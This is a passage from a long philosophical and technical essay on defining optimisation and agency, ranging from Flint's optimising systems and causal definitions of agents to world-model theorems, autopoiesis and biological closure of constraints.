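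Flint treats a person trying to earn money, together with the economy, as an optimising system, because the person can get round many obstacles. The person's liver is a necessary part of this system, but Flint rejects the question of whether it is the part that optimises. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This does not quite answer Filan's point. In the discussion, Filan was happy to call the liver an optimiser, since it helps keep conditions in the body steady, but he denied that it optimises his income. Flint's own definition can draw that distinction if we apply it to a smaller system, made up of the liver, the pancreas and the blood. Together they bring blood sugar back towards its usual level after a meal, but if someone steals Filan's money, nothing in this system will restore his bank balance.

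Flint declines to pick out an optimiser, which also creates a problem for anyone who wants to define agents. We can call the cat, the mouse and the garden an optimising system without settling whether the cat is an agent.

### An attractor by another name

Flint notes that his target set is called an *attractor* in dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time. A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussions of rationality and AI, went further and argued that Flint's definition is simply the standard one. According to the reviewer, even the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a system pushed to another point in its basin is in the same position as one that started there.

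If so, the definition covers everything with an attractor. A metal bar will reach an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat. A large black hole in the middle of a galaxy may swallow much of what surrounds it. When a reader raised the black hole, Flint accepted that it was an optimising system and said he therefore did not yet have a very good definition of agency. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group looking for a formal definition of optimisation, similarly counts attractors as optimisers, however boring, and treats agents as a more interesting class within them.

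Other readers thought the definition left things out. To find the lowest value of *x*² − 6*x*, a program can improve an estimate step by step, as Flint's does. Another can set the slope, 2*x* − 6, to zero and solve the equation, which gives *x* = 3. Both programs solve the optimisation problem, but the second has no estimate that gradually improves, and if someone overwrites the 6 with an 8 halfway through, it will answer 4 and never recover. The computer does pass through a series of physical states, but those states do not return to course after a disturbance. Flint's definition fits systems that stay on course better than systems that find the best answer, though people ordinarily call what both do optimisation.

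The definition also requires the target set to be "small" without specifying how to measure the size of a set of states. Suppose a program does nothing but repeatedly set a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 bits, the program takes 256 possible values to one. If it has 64 bits, the program takes about 18 billion billion values to one, so the target is a far smaller share of its basin, but the task is no harder. Yudkowsky's count of outcomes also requires a way to measure sets of states.

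Counting every arrangement of atoms makes the problem worse. Entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can see, tends to rise in a closed system. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, it gives off heat, and there are more ways to arrange the atoms as a grown mushroom in warm air than as spores and fresh soil. By that count, the target set is larger than the set of states the box started from.

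Yudkowsky's essay suggests why mushrooms still look like an achievement. If a switch decides whether the world survives, forcing it into the right position gives off a little heat somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so relative to their preferences the world has become more orderly. A mushroom also makes the world more orderly if one counts its shape and ignores the warmth of the air, but then the target is small only because somebody chose to count the shape and not the warmth.

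Flint's two other repairs are to assume an outside source of power or to consider only what a system does up to a certain time. Dovetail likewise suggests that optimisation may be temporary. Many physical systems are ergodic, so in the long run they pass through all the states open to them and don't stay in any target state forever.

Some goals also have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, so no state counts as having reached the goal. One could replace the target set with a ranking of states and ask whether the system tends to move towards higher-ranked ones. Flint was wary of this because every system does so under some ranking, just as every system has some goal in the framework of McGregor and colleagues. Dovetail lists the same problem first among its difficult cases. Its members do not think the problem rules out a definition,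 but they expect a good definition to explain why it doesn't.

### Learning which world one is in

The LessWrong reviewer thought that Flint had missed what makes an agent dangerous or interesting, and proposed the formula "agency = optimization + learning". A ball reaches the bottom of its own valley, whereas an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. For example, a cat in a strange house soon learns where the food is.

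The reviewer was concerned with risks from AI. If optimisation alone were the problem, the same category would have to include pandemics, since bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, even though these risks call for very different remedies. The learning condition separates both from a machine that can work out how to achieve its goal in circumstances its makers never considered.

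The condition excludes the thermostat only if the class includes worlds that call for different rules. A thermostat can keep both a draughty room and a snug one at 20 degrees without learning anything, and without information about which room it is in, because the same rule works in both. If an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that "on" means "off", the thermostat will keep the heater off when the room is cold, whereas Ashby's homeostat could recover from a reversed connection by trying other settings.

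The formula also seems to exclude some plausible agents. A spider that has never met another spider can build a web and repair it when it tears. If she turned out to inherit every rule she uses and never change one, then under the formula she would be no more an agent than the ball. Its defenders could accept this, or they could count adjusting to the positions of the twigs as learning. But then adjusting to the temperature of a room might count as learning too.

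### Selection and control

Several of these disputes arise because "optimiser" covers two kinds of thing. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski proposed separating them, though he lacked a precise formal definition of the difference and relied on examples. *Selection* means trying many options, judging each and keeping the best, while *control* means acting when there is only one attempt and every step affects the result.

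*Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same distinction, illustrates it with a search for a target somewhere in space. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards more heat and cannot take back a wrong turn. Someone with a device that could teleport them anywhere and back could visit one place after another until they found the target, losing only a little time on each wrong guess.

A thermostat is a controller that does no selecting, because it never compares what would happen with the heating on and with it off. Demski puts plants in the same category, as "very complex thermostats" that have no explicit target but still achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. He says guided missiles mostly belong there too, though they may contain a simple model of where the target is. A missile that calculates its course from a formula, without searching through possible courses,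 isn't a selection process. Demski notes that such a missile has no "goal" in the sense used by some AI researchers, who reserve the word for systems that search for options that score well.

A chess program's play involves both control and selection. Playing the game is control, because each move is final and affects the result. Choosing a move is selection, because the program evaluates many possible moves first. The program that solves an equation in one go does neither, because it doesn't try out options and has no changing situation to manage.

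Selection gives Filan something definite to look for inside a system, and it would exclude the thermostat, the cap and the liver. But selection alone does not make something an agent. Flint's square-root program looks much more like selection than control, because it tries one estimate after another and only the last one matters, yet hardly anybody would call it an agent. Many people would be willing to call a plant at least something like an agent, even though it only controls on Demski's account.

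The cat may be doing both at once. It is certainly a controller, because it has one chance to pounce and must adjust as the mouse moves. It may also compare several routes along the wall before it jumps, but that depends on what happens in its brain. Two cats might take the same route even if only one of them had considered any others.

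## A mouse and a rock in a pipe: whether behaviour would change if its effects changed

A rock that rolls into a drainpipe may happen to fit it and stop the water. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run past it, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would have chosen a bigger plug.

Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes the rock, which the compression test can wrongly classify as an agent. It is also meant to identify which part of a system is the agent, a question that Flint's account of optimising systems left open.

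### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

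0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Changing either the ice or the cheese reverses the best choice, but changing both leaves it the same.

| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Chance if it tries right | Chance if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

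A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. Here, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. But the same graph would fit a clockwork toy built to always head right.

To tell the mouse from the toy, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a *mechanism*, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. In most of physics, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in a flat country and a mountainous one. But the mouse's decision rule changes when the slipperiness of the ice or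 the usual location of the cheese changes, so the mouse's diagram needs arrows from those two mechanisms to the decision rule, while the toy's diagram has none.

These extra arrows can reveal influence that an ordinary diagram leaves out. Some researchers had proposed that a system recommending online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by making people's views more extreme. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such models from data on how past users reacted. If recommendations began to shift people's opinions differently, the model would change, and so would the system's policy, which means the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

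### Finding the decision and the goal

The diagram can be worked out from experiments, without knowing in advance which variables are decisions. The procedure relies on interventions:

1. Hold every variable fixed except two, and change one of them. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, find out whether the variable at its start matters for its own sake. Stop that variable from affecting anything else, and see whether the mechanism at the arrow's end still responds.
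3. Find out whether the response depends on having an effect. Stop the variable at the arrow's end from affecting anything, and see whether its mechanism stops responding.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, label the variable at its start a goal and the one at its end a decision. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

If someone handed out the cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ended up, the mouse would no longer have any reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the diagram, so it passes the test in step 2. If the ice instead carried the mouse left or right at random, whatever it tried to do, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its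 goal.

A lump of soft clay shows why step 3 matters. In a wider pipe the clay would spread further, so it does better than the rock. But it would spread the same way if someone had shut off the water for good and its shape made no difference to the flow, whereas a plumber would not fit a plug to a dry pipe.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. The first is that agents always choose the best policy for their goals, and the second is that they never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The third is that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. The fourth is that each agent's decisions can affect its own goals and that separate agents don't share a goal. The fifth is that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way that steps 2 and 3 test for. This last assumption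 settles part of the dispute in advance, because the procedure would label anything that responded this way a decision, even if no agent made it.

No real mouse always chooses the best policy. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds real decisions if the experimenters can change something that matters enough to the agent, but it may label other things as decisions too. The procedure treats a person and a robot working towards the same goal as one agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits from its choices only because they change another agent's policy.

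The results depend on which variables the diagram includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer. But it means that a variable labelled as a decision can describe an object that didn't make the decision. The number of agents can also change with the diagram's level of detail. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how good they will be. A detailed diagram shows these as two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent.

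### A thermostat and the people who made it

A thermostat cannot adapt if someone alters its heater to cool the room. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is.

They draw a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. If engineers freeze the policy after training, it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy.

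Kenton and colleagues regard this as an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It helps explain why a thermostat seems more purposeful than a rock. It also distinguishes a rock that rolled into the pipe from an identical one that a plumber chose because it fitted, since the plumber would have chosen a different rock for a wider pipe.

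But the plumber is already an agent without the rock. Filan's bottle cap is also part of an agent if one includes the factory, which would have made a larger cap for a bottle with a wider neck. The same is true of hammers and teaspoons. Including the creation process therefore does not separate thermostats from other useful objects, and in each case the people do all the adapting.

The verdict on frozen policies is harder to accept. Suppose a warehouse robot spends all day going round obstacles to reach the right shelves. It would be odd if it had stopped being an agent when its engineers ended its training, since its behaviour didn't change. The distinction still helps to predict what the robot will do in new conditions. If a mechanic swaps its left and right motors, a robot that cannot adapt will keep turning the wrong way.

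Some frozen policies can still adapt. Suppose the robot's policy uses everything it has sensed since it was switched on, and its training included robots with swapped motors. It veers off course on its first trip, then steers correctly on later ones. The rule connecting its whole history to its actions is the same as before, so strictly speaking its policy has not changed. But if each trip counts as a separate trial, the rule it follows within a trip has changed. This is closer to how Kenton and colleagues treat the mouse, which learns between trials. Whether the robot is an agent may therefore depend on how its experience is divided into trials.

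### What it takes to be aware of a change

The definition requires the system to be "aware" that its actions have different effects, but the system need not have a mind. Kenton and colleagues mean only that the change happens before the system settles on a policy and can influence that policy. With a person, the experimenter can explain the change. With a mouse, the experimenter moves the cheese in every trial and waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled. If someone then moves the cheese back for a single trial, the mouse will probably go the wrong way, but this does not count against its being an agent, because the change came after its behaviour had settled.

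This lets defenders of the thermostat say that it failed to adapt only because nobody gave it information about the altered heater. The procedure is meant to test whether a system adapts, but it requires experimenters to make changes in a way that the agent's policy can respond to, which comes close to assuming that the system can adapt.

One could avoid this by deciding beforehand which senses the system may use and how many trials it will get. The thermostat would still fail, even though it senses temperature and a thousand nights of the heater cooling the room would give it plenty of evidence. Ashby's homeostat, which tries new connections when its magnets stray out of range, could adapt. An insect whose behaviour was entirely innate would fail however many trials it had, although natural selection might change how its descendants behaved. The test would then put the insect in the same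 category as the thermostat, which may seem too harsh.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. In their examples, a thermostat does not adapt at all, a self-driving car adapts to conditions around it, some robotic grippers can update their policy when part of the gripper responds less well to commands, and a person can abandon a strategy and try a different kind.

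They also require an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The original definition does not mention representation, and it isn't obvious that adaptation needs it. A mouse might adapt just by repeating whatever has worked most often lately, without representing the ice or the cheese.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control requires a model is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They noted that people had regarded making a model as only one way to design a regulator, and claimed to show that it was unavoidable. According to their abstract, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the elements of the two match one to one and stand in the same relations.

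In the theorem, a regulator succeeds by making the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, by minimising its entropy. Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats the room on some cold days but not on others, the temperature indoors varies more than it needs to. If two responses to cold weather lead to the same temperature, always using one of them is simpler. The best and simplest regulator therefore has one fixed response to each kind of weather, and this mapping from states to responses is the "model".

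The mapping may contain no information about the system. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees in any weather, the simplest regulator always does nothing. Its response is the same in every state, so nobody could learn about the weather from it, and it is not isomorphic with the weather in any useful sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, citing a 2021 discussion by Wentworth, and add that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem's idea of success also fits agency poorly, since a regulator that always kept a room at 50 degrees would do as well as one that always kept it at 20.

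### Models in robust and general agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) describe their result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their agent has to make good decisions after someone changes its environment. It knows what the change was but cannot practise in the new conditions. If it makes the best decision after every change in a certain large class, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal graph, with probabilities, of everything that affects its success.

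The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor cannot tell her patients apart and should treat them all if the chance that any one of them has a disease is above one half. A proportion *p* of her usual patients have it. Now suppose that a fraction *r* of the patients on her ward come from a group in which everyone has the disease. The chance that a patient has it is

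*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*.

If she starts treating patients when *r* passes 2/7, this chance must equal one half at that point, so *p* is 0.3. Someone who observes only her decisions can work out how common the disease is among her usual patients.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of such changes. The mouse needs to cope with far less to pass Kenton's test. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment on which success depends, such as diagnoses and predictions. It therefore excludes the mouse, whose choice affects its position, although Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

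Some of the changes must also alter which decision is best. Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. In a few finely balanced ones, a variable can affect how much the result varies without affecting its average, so the variable's effect can't be inferred from the best decision. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

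Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent, one that can pursue many goals in a single unchanging environment, must learn a model of that environment. The model is an estimate of the probability that an action in one state will lead to another state. They are replying to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

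To recover such a probability, they give the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a mouse that will cross the ice 20 times could use its first move to choose between aiming to slip on at most n crossings and aiming to slip on more than n. If it moves as intended with probability 0.75, the best choice changes when n reaches 5. An observer who sees the mouse change its choice there can estimate its chance of slipping as 5/20, or 0.25.

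The agent does not have to be perfect. Suppose that it achieves every goal of up to *n* steps at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. If the true probability is *P*, then

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.75 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 for goals of 11 steps and about 0.065 for goals of 101 steps. Agents that can manage longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about the world, though they don't need to know much about very unlikely events.

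Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to manage longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of an environment with finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent always makes the best choice. A mouse with one move to make needs to know only which way is better, not that its chance of success is 0.70.

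Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows. The theorem would also apply to a huge lookup table like Block's that listed the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover the probabilities by consulting the table, even though the table might have no separate part that worked as a model of the ice.

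In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random. The result requires these agents to achieve each goal more than half as often as the best possible agent. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin whenever it had to choose between two goals, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that do not act at random, goals with just two alternative sequences of steps are enough to recover the probabilities.

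More surprisingly, the result holds for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the environment, even those to which all states look the same. A blind mouse can achieve the goals in the proof by wandering at random, because it will eventually cross the ice often enough. It still has to know its chance of slipping to choose the more promising goal with its first move. The goals concern what really happens on the ice, so the mouse can achieve one without knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observed, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, since wandering at random is the best strategy only when time doesn't matter.

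## A candle flame and a living cell: systems that maintain themselves

Kenton and colleagues' test can identify cheese as a mouse's goal, but it does not explain why the mouse has that goal. One explanation is that a mouse has to eat to stay alive, whereas a watch continues to exist whether or not it tells the time. On this view, living things have goals of their own because their existence depends on what they do.

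### Kant's watch and tree

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared organisms with watches. In both, each part seems to exist for the sake of others. A wheel in a watch is there to turn the next wheel, as a tree's roots are there to supply its leaves with water. But the wheels do not produce one another. A watchmaker made them all, and if one is lost, the rest cannot replace it.

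A tree's parts produce one another. The leaves make the sugar that the roots need to grow, and the roots take up the water and minerals that go into new leaves. Kant pointed out that repeatedly stripping a tree of its leaves kills it. He called a thing a *natural purpose* if it is both cause and effect of itself in this way. Nahas distinguishes extrinsic purpose, which a maker or user gives to an artefact, from intrinsic purpose, which belongs to an organism because each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others.

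Kant thought that people cannot understand an organism without judging it as if it had a purpose. He did not claim to have proved that trees have purposes, since the purpose might lie only in how people think. He also denied that any future Newton would explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws. The biologist Ernst Haeckel later said that Darwin was this Newton. Natural selection explains how grass came to have its intricate structure, but not how a single plant keeps itself going from day to day.

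### How a flame keeps itself burning

A candle flame is a much simpler thing that keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax around the wick, the wick draws up the liquid, and the heat vaporises it. The vapour burns and gives off more heat. Hot gas rises from the flame, carrying away the carbon dioxide and pulling in fresh air from below. If someone puts a jar over the candle, the oxygen runs out and the flame goes out.

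The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls such a system *self-maintenant*, because its activity helps to maintain the conditions it needs. A flame lasts only while it burns, whereas the ball at the bottom of Flint's valley stays there without doing anything.

Bickhard, and later Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, found the first trace of a norm in how a flame maintains itself. A flame draws in air, without which it would go out. The light it casts on a reader's page does not help keep it burning, even though the light is what the reader wants. One can therefore separate the effects that contribute to the flame's existence from those that do not, without asking what anybody wants the candle for.

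This is only a trace, since a flame can do nothing when its wax runs low. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, call it controversial whether such systems determine themselves at all. One reason for doubt is that the flame only uses up the wick and wax and did not make them.

### Autopoiesis

According to Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself*, people usually try to define life by listing either what living things consist of, such as proteins and DNA, or what they typically do, such as grow and reproduce. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela looked instead for a form of organisation that all living things share. They called it *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production".

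An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and must make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A cell meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions produce molecules that take part in the same reactions, and some of these molecules form a membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings.

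An explosion meets at most the first condition. Each reaction sets off more of the same kind, but nothing holds the process together as a unit. Steve Battle uses explosions to show that a chemical network need not be alive. A flame probably fails the second condition too. Its visible edge is only where the wax vapour meets the air, and no part of the flame builds that edge or holds it in place.

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) call a system *allopoietic* if it produces something other than itself, as a car factory does. Their own example is the ribosome, a structure in the cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes consist partly of proteins that ribosomes have built, but a ribosome is still allopoietic because its own work does not assemble it, and only the whole cell produces itself.

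The definition of autopoiesis does not mention reproduction. Varela and colleagues argue that a living thing must exist before it can reproduce, so reproduction cannot be what makes it alive. One advantage of this definition is that a sterile mule counts as alive. The definition can also be applied to a single organism without reference to its ancestors or descendants.

### A membrane on a grid

Varela and colleagues wrote a computer model to show autopoiesis in something simpler than a cell. The model is a grid that holds three kinds of particle. *Substrate* particles fill most of the grid and serve as raw material. A *catalyst* turns two neighbouring substrate particles into one *link*, at most once per time step. Links drift and can bond when they meet. Each link bonds to no more than two others, so they form chains.

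A chain sometimes closes into a ring with a catalyst inside. Substrate can pass through the ring, but catalysts and unbonded links cannot. The catalyst therefore keeps receiving raw material, and the new links it makes stay inside.

Every link has a small, fixed chance of decaying back into substrate at each step. When a link in the ring decays, it leaves a gap. If an unbonded link drifts into the gap, it bonds to the broken ends and the ring is whole again. If none arrives in time, the catalyst may drift out, and the links it makes will no longer collect where they can repair the ring.

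Varela and colleagues found that no structure could last unless the chance of decay was below about 0.01 per step. Simple arithmetic suggests why. The smallest ring with any space inside has about ten links. If each has a chance *p* of decaying, then the chance that at least one decays in a given step is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

With *p* = 0.01 this is about 10 per cent, so there are usually several steps to repair one gap before the next appears. With *p* = 0.05 it is 40 per cent. Large rings are also hard to maintain, because a ring of 20 links breaks about twice as often as a ring of ten but has more catalysts only if it happens to enclose them.

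If someone stopped the program while a ring was intact, every particle would stay in place, but the ring would no longer be autopoietic. Varela and colleagues compare it to a crystal, which one can define by the positions of its parts alone. An autopoietic system can replace every link in its membrane and remain the same system, as long as it keeps producing its components.

The published rules were incomplete. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they found that it needed an extra rule, chain-based bond inhibition, which stops an unbonded link from bonding while it is next to the middle of an existing chain. Without this rule, the spare links inside a ring soon bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so they clog the space around the catalyst and never reach gaps in the ring. McMullin and Varela discovered the rule only by going through unpublished source code for an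 early version of the model. They concluded that researchers should publish complete programs along with their results. In a separate review, McMullin discusses several other discrepancies between the published algorithm and the results published with it.

The repaired model does what Varela and colleagues had described, so the missing rule does not count against the definition of autopoiesis. It does show that self-repair depended on a detail nobody would have guessed from the definition. A membrane may form easily and still fail because its parts bond too readily.

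A more basic problem is that nothing in the model produces the catalyst. Varela and colleagues' six-step test for autopoiesis accepts components that the system does not produce, as long as they are permanent and necessary for producing the others. The ring passes with that exception, but it produces less of itself than a cell does. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, von Kamp (2002) denies that the original model contains autopoietic entities, though he thinks his extended version does. He also concludes that autopoiesis alone does not give a system much autonomy.

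Varela and colleagues say that autopoiesis can occur in any space, including the simulated space of a ring in a computer, but Maturana and Varela reserved the word "living" for autopoietic systems in physical space. The 1974 paper proposed looking for a physical example, such as a droplet enclosed by a fatty membrane whose molecules come from reactions inside it. Von Kamp reports that the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi later claimed that some self-reproducing micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules, were alive even though they had no genes.

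### From no purposes to intrinsic ones

Autopoiesis closely resembles Kant's natural purpose, but Maturana and Varela at first called living systems "purposeless". In their view, someone who says a cell makes a membrane in order to survive is relating the membrane to a result that interests the speaker. The cell's molecules just react with whatever is near them, and a full description of those reactions would cover everything the cell does.

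Varela later changed his mind. In "Life after Kant", published in 2002, the year after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives organisms real purposes. In their view, a system that has to keep producing itself has its own continuation as a goal, and its surroundings matter to it because they affect that goal. For example, sugar is just a chemical until there is a bacterium that needs it for food. Weber and Varela therefore thought Kant was too cautious when he treated an organism's purpose as something people merely read into it. They drew on Hans Jonas, who held that a living thing is concerned with its own existence because it has to keep renewing its own matter.

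The account of how a cell produces itself had hardly changed in those thirty years, but Varela had changed his view of what follows from it. Further discoveries about membranes are unlikely to show which of his views was right.

### Work, constraints and closure

A flame and a cell both need a steady supply of energy, but energy alone does not build anything. The biologist Stuart Kauffman illustrated this with a cannon in *Investigations* (2000). If gunpowder goes off on open ground, the gas spreads in every direction. Inside a cannon, the barrel leaves the gas only one way out, so the gas drives the ball forward. The barrel is a *constraint* that turns a release of energy into useful work.

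But it also took work to make the barrel, and firing the cannon does not produce another barrel. A cell completes the cycle by using energy to build membranes and enzymes, which channel energy into building more of them. Kauffman defined an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one such cycle of work. That definition would exclude the mule, which autopoiesis includes.

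Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, made the idea more precise. For them, a structure is a constraint on a process over a certain length of time if

- the process goes differently with the structure than without it;
- the features of the structure that make this difference stay the same during that time.

Over an afternoon, a riverbed is a constraint on the river's flow, because it directs the water and hardly changes. Over ten thousand years the river reshapes the bed, so the bed is not a constraint on that scale. A log on a fire affects the fire, but it is not a constraint on its own burning, because the fire consumes it.

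A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its upkeep, and at least one other depends on it. Matter and energy still flow in and out of the system. Mossio (2013) adds in *Closure, causal* that the parts must together help determine the conditions under which the whole can exist.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, give the heart and lungs as an example. During a heartbeat, which lasts about a second, the heart's chambers and valves direct the flow of blood without changing much themselves, so the heart is a constraint on the flow. Over weeks, however, its muscle cells have to replace worn-out proteins, which takes energy and therefore oxygen. The oxygen enters the blood through the thin walls of the lungs, which also stay much the same from one breath to the next. The lungs need repair too, and the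 blood that the heart pumps brings the materials. Each organ is therefore a constraint over seconds and a product over weeks, and each helps to produce the other. The air passes through both processes but is not part of the closure.

Self-maintenance can be used to define what an organ is for. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) says that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part, and if different parts of the system make different contributions. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps to maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The thumping sound the heart makes is not a function, even though doctors find it useful.

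### What the cell has and the flame lacks

A cell contains many constraints of this kind. One enzyme speeds up a reaction that makes fatty molecules for the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzyme from drifting away and holds in the materials that ribosomes use to make it. The enzyme comes through each reaction unchanged, but it eventually breaks down. The cell then replaces it through processes that other parts of the cell control.

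A flame has no such division of labour. Its heat and draught are aspects of one pattern of burning gas. The wick is a separate structure that carries fuel to the flame, but the flame burns it away and cannot replace it.

Yet the flame does build one useful structure. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that the rising air cools the outer rim of the wax while the middle melts, forming a small cup that holds the liquid wax feeding the flame. The cup directs the flow of wax, and its shape depends on the flame's draught. If the flame's steady pattern also counts as a constraint, then the cup and the flame help maintain each other, and the candle seems to have a small closure of constraints.

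A defender of closure could refuse to count the flame as a constraint, or accept that closure comes in degrees. A clearer difference is that a cell makes the molecules from which it builds its membrane and enzymes, so it can replace its working parts. The flame only melts a shape into wax that somebody else supplied, and the candle gets shorter until it goes out.

Soto and Sonnenschein also stress that cells, unlike flames, have a history. A flame can start wherever there is fuel and enough heat, but every cell alive today came from an earlier cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. But it is unclear whether history is essential to self-maintenance. The first cells cannot have come from cells, and if a chemist assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, the copy would repair its membrane just as the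 original does.

### From staying alive to having goals

Even if a cell maintains itself more fully than a flame does, that may not mean it has goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, and argue that persistence is too weak a standard for agency. Like Flint's definition, this standard includes too many cases.

The fact that something persists does not by itself make one outcome a success and another a failure. A bacterium will die if it stops taking in sugar, so it needs sugar to live. It does not follow that the bacterium *ought* to take in sugar, or that it has failed at something if it starves. Similarly, people may be annoyed or relieved when a candle goes out, but the flame has not broken any rule.

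The usual reply is that living things are *precarious*. A system is precarious if its processes would run down without the organisation they sustain. A stone can last a thousand years without doing anything, so its existence gives no basis for calling a change in its surroundings good or bad. A cell begins to fall apart if it stops working, so its surroundings can support or threaten it whether or not anyone is watching. Soto and Sonnenschein quote the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who wrote that "life is not indifferent to the conditions in which it is possible".

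This is a good reply to the early Maturana and Varela, who thought that purposes came only from an observer's interests. No observer decided that a cell's survival should depend on its membrane but not on the exact position of each water molecule. But a flame is precarious too, so if precariousness is enough for a system to have norms, a flame has them, however faint. Someone who also requires closure has to explain why norms appear only when the parts of a precarious system begin to replace one another.

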